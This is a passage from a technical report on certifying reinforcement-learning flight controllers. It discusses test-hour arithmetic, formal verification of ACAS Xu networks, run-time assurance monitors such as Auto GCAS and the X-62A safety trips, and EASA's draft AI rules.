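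Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe this loss of traceability from the point of view of three aerospace manufacturers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". It adds that a fixed model may give different outputs for the same input. That applies to language models that choose words partly at random, but it is a minor problem for a flight controller, because engineers can switch off a policy's random element after training. The same input on the same computer should then produce the same command.

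Code coverage also loses most of its value. In many networks, each neuron outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger, so the code contains one simple decision that it repeats for every neuron. Almost any test produces both positive and negative sums, which exercise both outcomes. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Yet a network of 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each combination that can occur is a separate linear control law, and one test tries only one of them. Cofer (2023) adds that such coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

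### Where the current rules still work

The existing process can handle some neural networks. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to approve a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The network performs a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have reached level C for selected systems, including one that reads runway signs, but that standard methods are not sufficient for higher levels. The new standard that regulators and industry are drafting will also go no higher than level C at first.

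This matches an earlier finding by the standards bodies. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared the existing standards with the way developers build learned systems. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that the standards were not adequate for safety-critical uses.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into existing certification rules than either of these examples. A network that recognises signs learns from correctly labelled pictures, so engineers can inspect the pictures and test the network on others they held back. An agent that learns to fly has no such set of correct answers. Its experience comes from a simulator and depends on which actions its policy chose.

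Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, found no accepted way to show that a reinforcement learning system complies with the rules. They want applicants to show that the simulated aircraft and surroundings match the real ones, and they treat a retrained network as a new model to certify. EUROCAE, a European body helping to write a new standard, aims to publish its study of the gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

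### Three billion hours without a failure

If nobody can read the design, an alternative is to ignore it and fly the controller until its record is convincing. The calculation used earlier for crash-free drone flights also works for flight hours. With a constant failure rate λ per hour, the probability of flying *T* hours without a failure is:

P = e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, testers need enough flying to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

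T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340,000 years to log that many hours, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise *T* to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, makes this argument about ordinary programs. It considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

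They also rejected having separate teams write versions of the same program and then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. In one experiment, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than chance would explain. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if a misunderstanding shared by the teams makes both versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Voting among several learned policies has the same weakness, because policies trained in one simulator can all acquire the same faults from its errors.

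Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion for conventional flight software either. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". The testing argument therefore applies equally to conventional and learned control laws. Authorities accept conventional laws because people can examine their design, which they largely cannot do with a neural network.

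### Why a fast simulator does not settle it

Supporters can reply that simulated hours can now replace real ones. Saab's figures imply that a billion flight hours can be simulated in about an hour, so 3 billion would take about three hours. Butler and Finelli thought accelerated testing had little promise for flight control, partly because such software already used most of its computer's capacity. Modern graphics processors have largely removed that obstacle.

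The harder problem is that the result applies only to the simulated aircraft. Suppose a real aircraft meets a condition that the simulator omits, such as an unusual build-up of ice, once in 10 million hours, and the controller fails one time in ten when this happens. These failures would then occur once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A simulation of 3 billion hours would miss all of the roughly 30 such failures expected in the same number of real flight hours.

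Rare conditions matter most at these rates, but the simulator is least reliable in them because engineers have little flight data to check it against. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) calls simulation necessary but insufficient, because models are inaccurate and engineers make wrong assumptions about the environment, the operators and the computer.

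A learned controller is especially vulnerable to this problem if engineers test it in the simulator they trained it in. For example, more flights in the small interceptor drone's simulator would not have revealed its coding error. A second simulator, built by a different team from different data, would be a better test, but both teams might leave out the same effect.

Simulation is much better at showing that a controller is unsafe than that it is safe, because even a billion safe simulated flights leave the simulator's accuracy in doubt. One realistic simulated crash is enough to send the controller back to its developers. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* calls for extensive simulation under randomly varied conditions before any flight test.

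### Proving what a network will command

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a statement holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. An invented network with a single neuron shows the principle. It turns the angle of attack α, in degrees, into a nose-up command *u*:

u = 4 − max(0, α − 20)

An engineer wants to prove that the network never commands nose-up when the angle of attack, α, is 24 degrees or more. Above 20 degrees the neuron is active, so *u* = 24 − α, which is zero or negative throughout this range, and the network does not command nose-up. Below 20 degrees the neuron is inactive, but those angles are outside the range. The engineer can therefore cover infinitely many angles by checking two cases. With 300 neurons, each either active or inactive, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so practical methods have to avoid checking each one.

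Researchers have tried many such methods on ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions by advising a weak turn, a strong turn or no turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The networks' advice can be checked against the table, whereas an agent learning aerobatics would have no such set of correct answers.

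*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. After splitting about a tenth of the neurons, the program could often work out the state of all the rest. The researchers used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
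| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| With a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not given |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11.1 hours |

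Six of the ten properties held on every network the team checked. These proofs are far stronger evidence than code coverage, because each one covers a whole region of inputs and a failed proof can produce an actual counterexample. A small weakness is that the program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the team could not completely rule out a rounding error.

### From the network to the aircraft's motion

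None of these properties rules out a collision, because each concerns a single piece of advice and not the flight that follows. The one-neuron controller has the same limitation. Suppose the angle of attack passes 24 degrees while rising at 10 degrees per second, and the elevator can slow the rise by 20 degrees per second every second. The angle then increases by another 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 degrees, to 26.5 degrees. The aircraft exceeds its 25-degree limit even though, as the engineer proved, the network never commands nose-up above 24 degrees.

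A proof about the aircraft has to combine the network with equations of motion. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states for this purpose. If *I* is the set of permitted starting states and *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, the reachable set is:

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) is in I}

The system is safe over a given period if R(t) contains no unsafe state at any time during that period. R(t) is difficult to calculate because each command changes the aircraft's state, which changes the next command.

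Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided every situation in which the aircraft were within 500 feet at the same height into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advice needed to reach that group, and repeated the step. If the chain led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete path to a near-collision.

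The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, so sensor errors, slow responses and intruder manoeuvres could not have caused these failures. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back. The networks were an early prototype, and retraining might remove some of the faults, but the earlier proofs about single pieces of advice had not exposed this behaviour.

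Random simulation found some of the same dangers but missed many. When the aircraft started at different heights, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions, all with the drone flying slower than 350 feet per second. The backward search found one with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof of safety for drones flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before they reach the network. An aircraft could carry this version, and Bak and Tran suggest it might suit certification because it behaves like a large table that a computer can check entry by entry.

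An aerobatic controller would be much harder to check in this way. With five inputs and 50 possible values for each, a grid has about 310 million points, which a computer could check in a third of a second at a billion checks a second. With 12 inputs, fewer than the Turkish agents receive, the grid has 2.4 × 10²⁰ points and would take about 7,700 years. Lockheed's dogfighting policies also had 12,288 hidden units, compared with 300 here. Bak and Tran could treat the drone as a point that turns at a fixed rate, but modelling an aircraft near the stall requires the full equations of motion. Any proof would also rely on the same uncertain aerodynamic data as the simulator.

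Recent work on learned flight controllers therefore tends to restrict what the learned part can do. The Delft team's learning controller on the Citation, for example, had no neural network. The compromise in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* keeps the linear stability checks usable, but it performed worse than a learned controller without a conventional structure.

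### Human pilots are not verified either

Nobody can trace a pilot's decision to a written requirement or prove what the pilot will do at an angle of attack of 24 degrees. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot currently quantify the probability of crew error. A safety assessment may assume that pilots respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, but developers of a neural network cannot make the same assumption about their software.

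Pilots would also fail the one-in-a-billion test. In the accident record from which regulators derived that figure, systems caused only a tenth of serious accidents, and crew error was a large part of the rest. If an agent had to match only the overall rate of one serious accident per million hours, it would need to fly about 3 million hours without one to show that it did. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could do this in a year. But an authority would have to let the whole fleet fly before it had the evidence, which is easier to justify for small drones than for aircraft with people on board.

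Authorities regulate pilots through licensing, medical checks and repeated tests. An examiner sees a candidate fly only a few manoeuvres, but long experience with other pilots shows what someone who passes can usually do. There is no comparable experience with learned agents, and their abilities can be oddly narrow. The Turkish agent that flew a good barrel roll near 4,000 feet distorted the manoeuvre at other heights. Neogi argues that a few tests of a physical part support wide conclusions because physical behaviour is mostly continuous, but that limited tests of learned software do not.

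Airliners also carry two pilots, so that each can notice the other's mistakes. Pilots can share a misunderstanding, but two copies of a frozen policy with the same inputs will always make the same mistakes. When investigators find that pilots are handling some emergency badly, airlines can change the training without making the earlier record irrelevant, whereas a retrained agent has to build up a new record.

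The FAA does not intend to treat an agent as a pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its roadmap warns against personifying AI and holds designers and developers accountable for it. This is sensible because a pilot's licence relies partly on the pilot's own judgement about when to stop. Neogi asks what people now contribute to safety in the jobs that software might take over. Accident statistics count pilots' errors but seldom the failures they catch. An agent that made no more errors than pilots could therefore still make flying less safe if it caught fewer failures.

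## Limiting a learned controller with a conventional safety monitor

If engineers cannot verify a neural network, they can instead verify a simpler program that runs beside it, an approach called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an untrusted primary controller, which may be a learned agent or a human pilot, and a monitor that checks its commands before they reach the aircraft. When a command would make an accident unavoidable, a backup controller takes over. ASTM's industry standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers this approach as an alternative to the usual evidence about how developers designed the software.

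### When the monitor takes over

At each time step, the agent proposes a command. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state that command would produce one step later, then simulates the backup controller's recovery from that state. If the whole recovery stays within the limits, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the monitor discards it and the backup controller begins the recovery at once. The recovery should still work, because it passed the check at the previous step.

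In symbols, the agent keeps control as long as:

c(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T

Here x(t) is the predicted state *t* seconds into the recovery, and *c* is the distance remaining to the nearest limit. By time *T* the aircraft must be in a state it can hold safely, such as a level circle above the terrain. The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be inside its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall.

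A dive shows what the monitor has to calculate. If speed stays constant, the equation for pitch given earlier for the X-62A leads to the height lost in a pull-out:

H = (V²/g) ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)]

*V* is speed, *N* is load factor and γ is the initial dive angle. The last column of the table adds the height lost in one second at the original rate of descent, to allow for rolling the wings level and building up the load factor.

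| Speed | Dive angle | Load factor | Height lost in pull-out | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 20° | 5 | 61 m | 129 m |
| 200 m/s | 45° | 5 | 288 m | 430 m |
| 250 m/s | 45° | 5 | 450 m | 627 m |
| 200 m/s | 45° | 3 | 557 m | 699 m |

The top row shows the descent from the Gripen example, in which an agent flew into the ground without exceeding any limit on speed, attitude or load. A monitor with a terrain map would take over at about 130 metres, nearly 13 seconds after the descent began.

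The calculation is accurate only if the aircraft model is. If ice or damage limits the aircraft in the second row to 4 g, it needs 521 metres, and a monitor that waits until 430 metres acts about 90 metres too late. Engineers can add a buffer, but a bigger buffer leaves less airspace for the agent.

Some monitors replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one, as the X-62A software did when it capped a pilot's pull at 4 g, instead of switching to a backup controller. This makes flight smoother but usually takes more computing. A monitor that switches may return control to the agent too early, and the agent may then repeat the command that caused the takeover. To prevent this, many designs keep the backup in control until the danger has passed.

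### The X-62A's safety trips

The Air Force used safety trips to protect the X-62A long before it carried learned agents. According to The Air Current, they were first proven in the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

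The school did not change the safety trips when it upgraded the aircraft for machine-learning software in 2022. Gray called this "hugely important", because the agents were completely unproven. He said every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

The safety trips also allowed engineers to retrain the agents daily. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, in general, engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not rely on assumptions about how that controller works. This applies only to changes to the agent, but the team also updated the flight control laws overnight, and a mistake in those could have affected the aircraft's ability to recover after a trip.

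The safety trips also end by handing the aircraft to a person, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over. A simpler monitor can also leave gaps, as *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) found with the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. Agents trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in July 2023, commanding load factor, roll rate and throttle. The jet's computer clipped each command to a fixed range and disconnected the agent if speed or height went outside set bounds. An automatic manoeuvre then levelled the aircraft and passed control to a remote pilot.

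Before the flights, the test team assumed that the agent could do anything at any time, and asked whether these protections would be enough. They found that the command limits could not prevent unsafe combinations of commands that were each acceptable alone. The limits also did not depend on earlier commands, so an agent could roll the aircraft left and right in growing oscillations without ever exceeding the permitted roll rate.

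The team also could not easily change the height and speed bounds, so they could test the automatic disconnection only by flying towards the real limits. With adjustable bounds, they could have set a temporary floor at a safe height and descended through it. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the "autonomy mode" display did not always mean that the agent was in control. Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect". The team covered some of the gaps with stricter test procedures, which would be harder to rely on in ordinary service.

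### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known monitor in regular service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is used on aircraft flown by human pilots. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map and, at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

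Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports 11 pilots saved in F-16s and one in an F-22. The totals may come from different dates or count saves differently. The Popular Science article also reports that the system is on all active F-22s, nearly all the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s.

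The system's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions last. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that a takeover is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 45-degree dive at 200 metres per second and 5 g, the system should therefore act between about 640 and 430 metres.

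The US Navy has tested a similar system on older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot first, then levels the wings and pulls up if the pilot does not react. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, 16 of them focused on needless warnings and takeovers. The aircraft behaved much as the simulator had predicted, and the team found only minor anomalies.

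Engineers could let the monitor act earlier with a learned agent than with a human pilot, who might resent the interruptions and switch it off. They would still have to consider needless takeovers, because a sudden pull-up can be dangerous in close formation.

### One miss in ten million

Suppose that an agent makes an error that would destroy the aircraft *p* times per hour, the monitor misses a fraction *q* of these errors, and the monitor itself causes *r* catastrophes per hour. The rate of catastrophes is then:

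P = pq + r

If the agent errs once in 100 hours and the limit is one catastrophe in a billion hours, *q* can be at most (1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/100), or one in ten million. It must be lower still if the monitor itself can cause accidents.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground. That is an excellent result for pilots, but a monitor that caught 98 per cent of the agent's errors would still miss one in 50, and an aircraft would be lost every 5,000 hours. To meet the limit with that monitor, the agent could err no more than once in 20 million hours, a rate nearly as hard to demonstrate as the original requirement.

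The difference comes from each monitor's purpose. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored proposal for light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) use a risk ratio, which is the number of collisions expected with the system divided by the number expected without it. Any ratio below one is an improvement, and a system that prevented 90 of 100 collisions but caused two new ones would score 0.12. LeClair and colleagues would accept one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 flight hours, because the aircraft is probably about to crash anyway by the time the system acts.

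That reasoning suits a safety net for licensed pilots in approved aircraft, but not a monitor meant to make an unapproved agent acceptable. If the agent alone would crash every 100 hours, the 98 per cent monitor scores 0.02, but an aircraft is still lost every 5,000 hours because the baseline is so poor.

Flight testing cannot establish a miss rate of one in ten million either. To be 95 per cent confident, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 30 million errors in a row. At one error per 100 hours, that would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing an agent directly against the one-in-a-billion limit. The monitor makes assurance easier only because engineers can analyse its rules and feed it artificial errors in simulation. Even so, LeClair and colleagues say that finding unsafe behaviours in Auto GCAS is still a significant challenge, although it follows clear, testable rules.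 They recommend large numbers of randomised simulations.

### Why the agent and monitor may fail together

Multiplying *p* by *q* gives the right answer only if *q* is the monitor's miss rate at the moments when the agent errs. If the agent and monitor fail independently, *q* is the same as the monitor's overall miss rate. However, *q* could be much higher for several reasons.

An agent and its monitor may share sensors. LeClair and colleagues describe a different protection system that could receive a false airspeed from an iced-up probe and push the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. If a false reading caused both the agent and its monitor to fail once in 10 million hours, with fatal results, that fault alone would occur at 100 times the limit of one in a billion hours. A shared terrain map could cause the same problem if a hill were missing from it, because the agent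 might plan a path through the hill and the monitor would not detect the error.

The agent is also most likely to err in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor's model of the aircraft is probably least accurate. Auto GCAS is designed not to act when the angle of attack is excessively high or the speed too low. These rules make sense when the aircraft cannot safely perform the standard pull-up, but they would leave it unprotected just after the agent had stalled it.

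Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor its own sensors and computer. LeClair and colleagues also want Auto GCAS to send its commands through a separate autopilot that moves the controls only at normal rates. A false command would then produce a gentler manoeuvre and give the pilot more time to disconnect the system. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a reason to count the crashes a safety system might cause as well as those it prevents.

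### Hazards with no safe recovery and limits nobody can write down

A monitor needs a safe state to steer the aircraft towards. A drone that can hover can stop in mid-air, and an aeroplane at height can circle, but an aeroplane about to touch down can do neither. Auto GCAS must not act during landing, when the aircraft is meant to approach the ground, or during aerial refuelling. An agent that flew those phases would need a different monitor or much stronger evidence that the agent itself was safe.

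In close air combat, the safe state also depends on the opposing aircraft. Levelling the wings and pulling up avoids the ground but may put the aircraft in its opponent's path. A monitor could simulate several escapes and check each against the opponent's possible movements. The more movements it allows for, the earlier it has to intervene, so it may end the fight before the agent has made a mistake.

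Engineers can monitor only what they can define. The 500-foot separation that Heron's agent ignored in the AlphaDogfight Trials would be an easy limit to write, but a rule to break off when the attack is no longer worth the risk would be hard, because it depends on the value of the target, the cost of the aircraft and what the opponent is likely to do. A monitor can therefore protect against hitting the ground, stalling or excessive load and still leave an agent free to make a disastrous tactical decision.

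### Agents trained with a monitor present

Engineers may want the monitor on during training, especially if it uses real equipment. The agent may then learn to rely on the monitor. Suppose the agent commands a steep dive, the monitor replaces the command with a pull-up, and the flight continues safely. If the training algorithm credits the good outcome to the dive command, the agent will not learn to avoid that command.

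In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft, in two dimensions and in three. They trained ten agents with each method, from different random starting points, then tested every agent 100 times with the monitor on and off. The table shows the average success rates of agents trained with PPO and a monitor that simulates the backup controller's recovery.

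| Task | Takeovers penalised in training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the safety monitor. The effect was severe in two-dimensional docking, but even there it varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point. Dependence was less common with SAC than with PPO, and penalising takeovers made it less likely but did not rule it out. None of the tasks involved an aircraft, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a flight controller would become dependent, but engineers can run the same test on a flight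 controller.

The most consistently successful agents trained without a monitor and received a penalty whenever they broke a safety limit. This is practical for aircraft because a crash in a simulator does no damage. Engineers could train the agent that way, measure its errors with the monitor off, and add the monitor before flight.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that an agent may come to depend on a monitor, but treats this as harmless if the monitor stays on when the agent is in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a monitor, but given no information about it, can still reach the best performance that the safety limits allow, with enough training. Many researchers had expected the monitor's interruptions to limit the agent's performance.

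The proof assumes that the monitor never lets the agent leave the safe region. A real monitor will sometimes fail, so it matters a great deal whether the agent has learned to depend on it. If training with the monitor raised the agent's error rate from once in 100 hours to once an hour, the monitor could miss only one error in a billion, rather than one in ten million. It would then have to meet the full safety requirement by itself.

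### What the FAA-sponsored research concluded

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report published in June 2026, assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft will do when something fails) as ways of reducing the risk from learned systems. It treats neither as a complete answer, and concludes that safety-critical uses will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommends new standards specific to AI and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI systems.

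Hobbs and colleagues are much more optimistic about run-time assurance and see it as a near-term path to certification, but they also say that it cannot replace some confidence in the primary controller. The arithmetic supports them, because cutting the agent's error rate by any factor raises the share of errors the monitor can miss by the same factor. An agent that erred once in 100,000 hours would need a monitor that missed no more than one error in 10,000, which engineers could test with about 30,000 realistic simulated errors. They would still have to show that the simulated errors resembled the agent's real ones.

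## The draft rules for approving learned systems

There is no public record of a civil authority certifying a learned flight controller. The FAA and EASA are working out how to approve learned systems, but neither has finished rules for reinforcement learning. The first civil approvals of AI will probably be for simpler jobs. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggests that the first may be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, and the next for systems that detect other aircraft.

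### Learning assurance

Reviewers can trace a requirement into ordinary code but not into a neural network's weights. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, evidence about how developers trained and tested the network. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, this evidence covers whether the training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative. Developers also need evidence that the network handles situations that were not in its training.

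Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests checking each level up the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, adapted this into a W for machine learning. Developers first assign requirements to the learned component, then prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, verify it again and test it against the requirements. The process also includes an independent check of the data and the learning. The second verification is worthwhile because a policy can behave differently on another computer, as Lockheed's dogfighting team found.

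EASA also wants developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they built the AI. Reviewers who cannot trace a command to a requirement can at least check that the network was working within those conditions. But a list of permitted ranges can give false confidence. Suppose the domain sets limits on 12 quantities, such as altitude, speed and weight, and training covers 90 per cent of each range. Training then covers 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, of the possible combinations. The rest could include a heavy aircraft flying slowly at high altitude, where a stall is more likely.

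### How much authority the AI has

EASA (2026) set out its levels of AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to a decision. The table gives the three higher levels, with examples from this field that are not EASA's.

| Level | What the AI does | Comparable system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Collins Aerospace's network that recommends cruising altitudes |
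| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | An agent flying the X-62A with a safety pilot |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | An agent flying an uncrewed fighter |

EASA divides Level 3 into Level 3A, where a person can intervene, perhaps remotely after an alert, and Level 3B, where nobody can.

The levels measure only a system's authority, so EASA also asks for more evidence when a failure would be more severe. A Level 2 system that adjusted the cabin temperature would need much less evidence than one that moved the elevator.

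EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. An applicant could hardly rely on a safety pilot during close passes like those between the X-62A and a crewed F-16.

### The November 2025 proposal

EASA has moved gradually towards binding rules, starting in 2021 with guidance for Level 1 only (Aviation Today, 2021). On 10 November 2025 it published its first formal draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning: supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in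 aviation*.

A learned flight control law would face a second obstacle even if EASA's draft rules had included reinforcement learning. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit AI systems to less critical functions. It would also forbid systems from learning in operation, so developers would train them on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

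The ban would exclude the controller that learned in flight to control Delft's Citation. It would not cover a frozen policy, but engineers could not retrain one overnight and fly it the next morning, as they did on the X-62A. The restriction is sensible for a first set of rules, because authorities have not yet agreed how to assess even a policy that stays the same. But it delays the use that supporters of adaptive control care about most, coping with unforeseen damage.

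Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for that year to connect the general requirements to its existing rules for aircraft, operations and other areas. The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA still had to respond to the comments on the first.

The second proposal may not cover reinforcement learning when it appears. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, bases it on the agency's 2024 guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning, which did not cover reinforcement learning. EASA could widen the scope, but it would then be turning guidance into rules soon after consulting on that guidance.

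The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical operations. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable on board. A strict reading of this view would rule out a neural network as a flight controller, however well it performed in tests.

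EASA is more flexible about explanation, and distinguishes what a pilot needs to know during a flight from what engineers and accident investigators need to know afterwards. A pilot supervising a learned control loop might need a display of the agent's planned path and a warning if it departs from that path. An investigator would want to know why the agent pulled too late, which is much harder to determine from the weights.

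### Reinforcement learning in the June 2026 guidance

EASA added reinforcement learning to its concept paper on AI in Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026. The new version also covers Level 3 AI and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August. The 239-page document is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

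Learning assurance fits some parts of reinforcement learning better than others. An agent's training data comes from a simulator, so to meet the requirement for correct and complete scenarios, the simulator must be accurate and cover the operational domain. Checking this carefully might have caught the coding error in the small interceptor drone's simulator.

The requirement that a model generalise applies directly to the trained policy. For example, an authority could accept the Turkish barrel-roll agent only for a narrow range of heights, or ask for more training.

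The reward is harder to cover, because a policy can learn the wrong behaviour from good data. A more accurate simulator, for example, would not have stopped Heron's agent from attacking head-on. An applicant would have to explain why each term is in the reward, what the designers left out, and what behaviour could score well while breaking a safety requirement. Some of this depends on judgement, so pilots and safety engineers would probably need to review the reward as well as programmers.

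Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B in 2050. Progress in AI would not necessarily bring these dates forward, because agents can already fly difficult manoeuvres but there is not enough evidence that they do so safely.

### The industry standard and the American approach

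Manufacturers usually show compliance by following an industry standard that the authorities have accepted. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing one for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. They planned to finish it in June 2026 but moved the date to December. The first edition covers supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and goes no higher than software level C.

A learned flight controller therefore falls outside the standard on two counts. EUROCAE is due to publish its study of reinforcement learning in June 2027, but the missing requirements would still have to be written and agreed after that. In the meantime, an applicant would have to propose its own method and persuade the authority to accept it.

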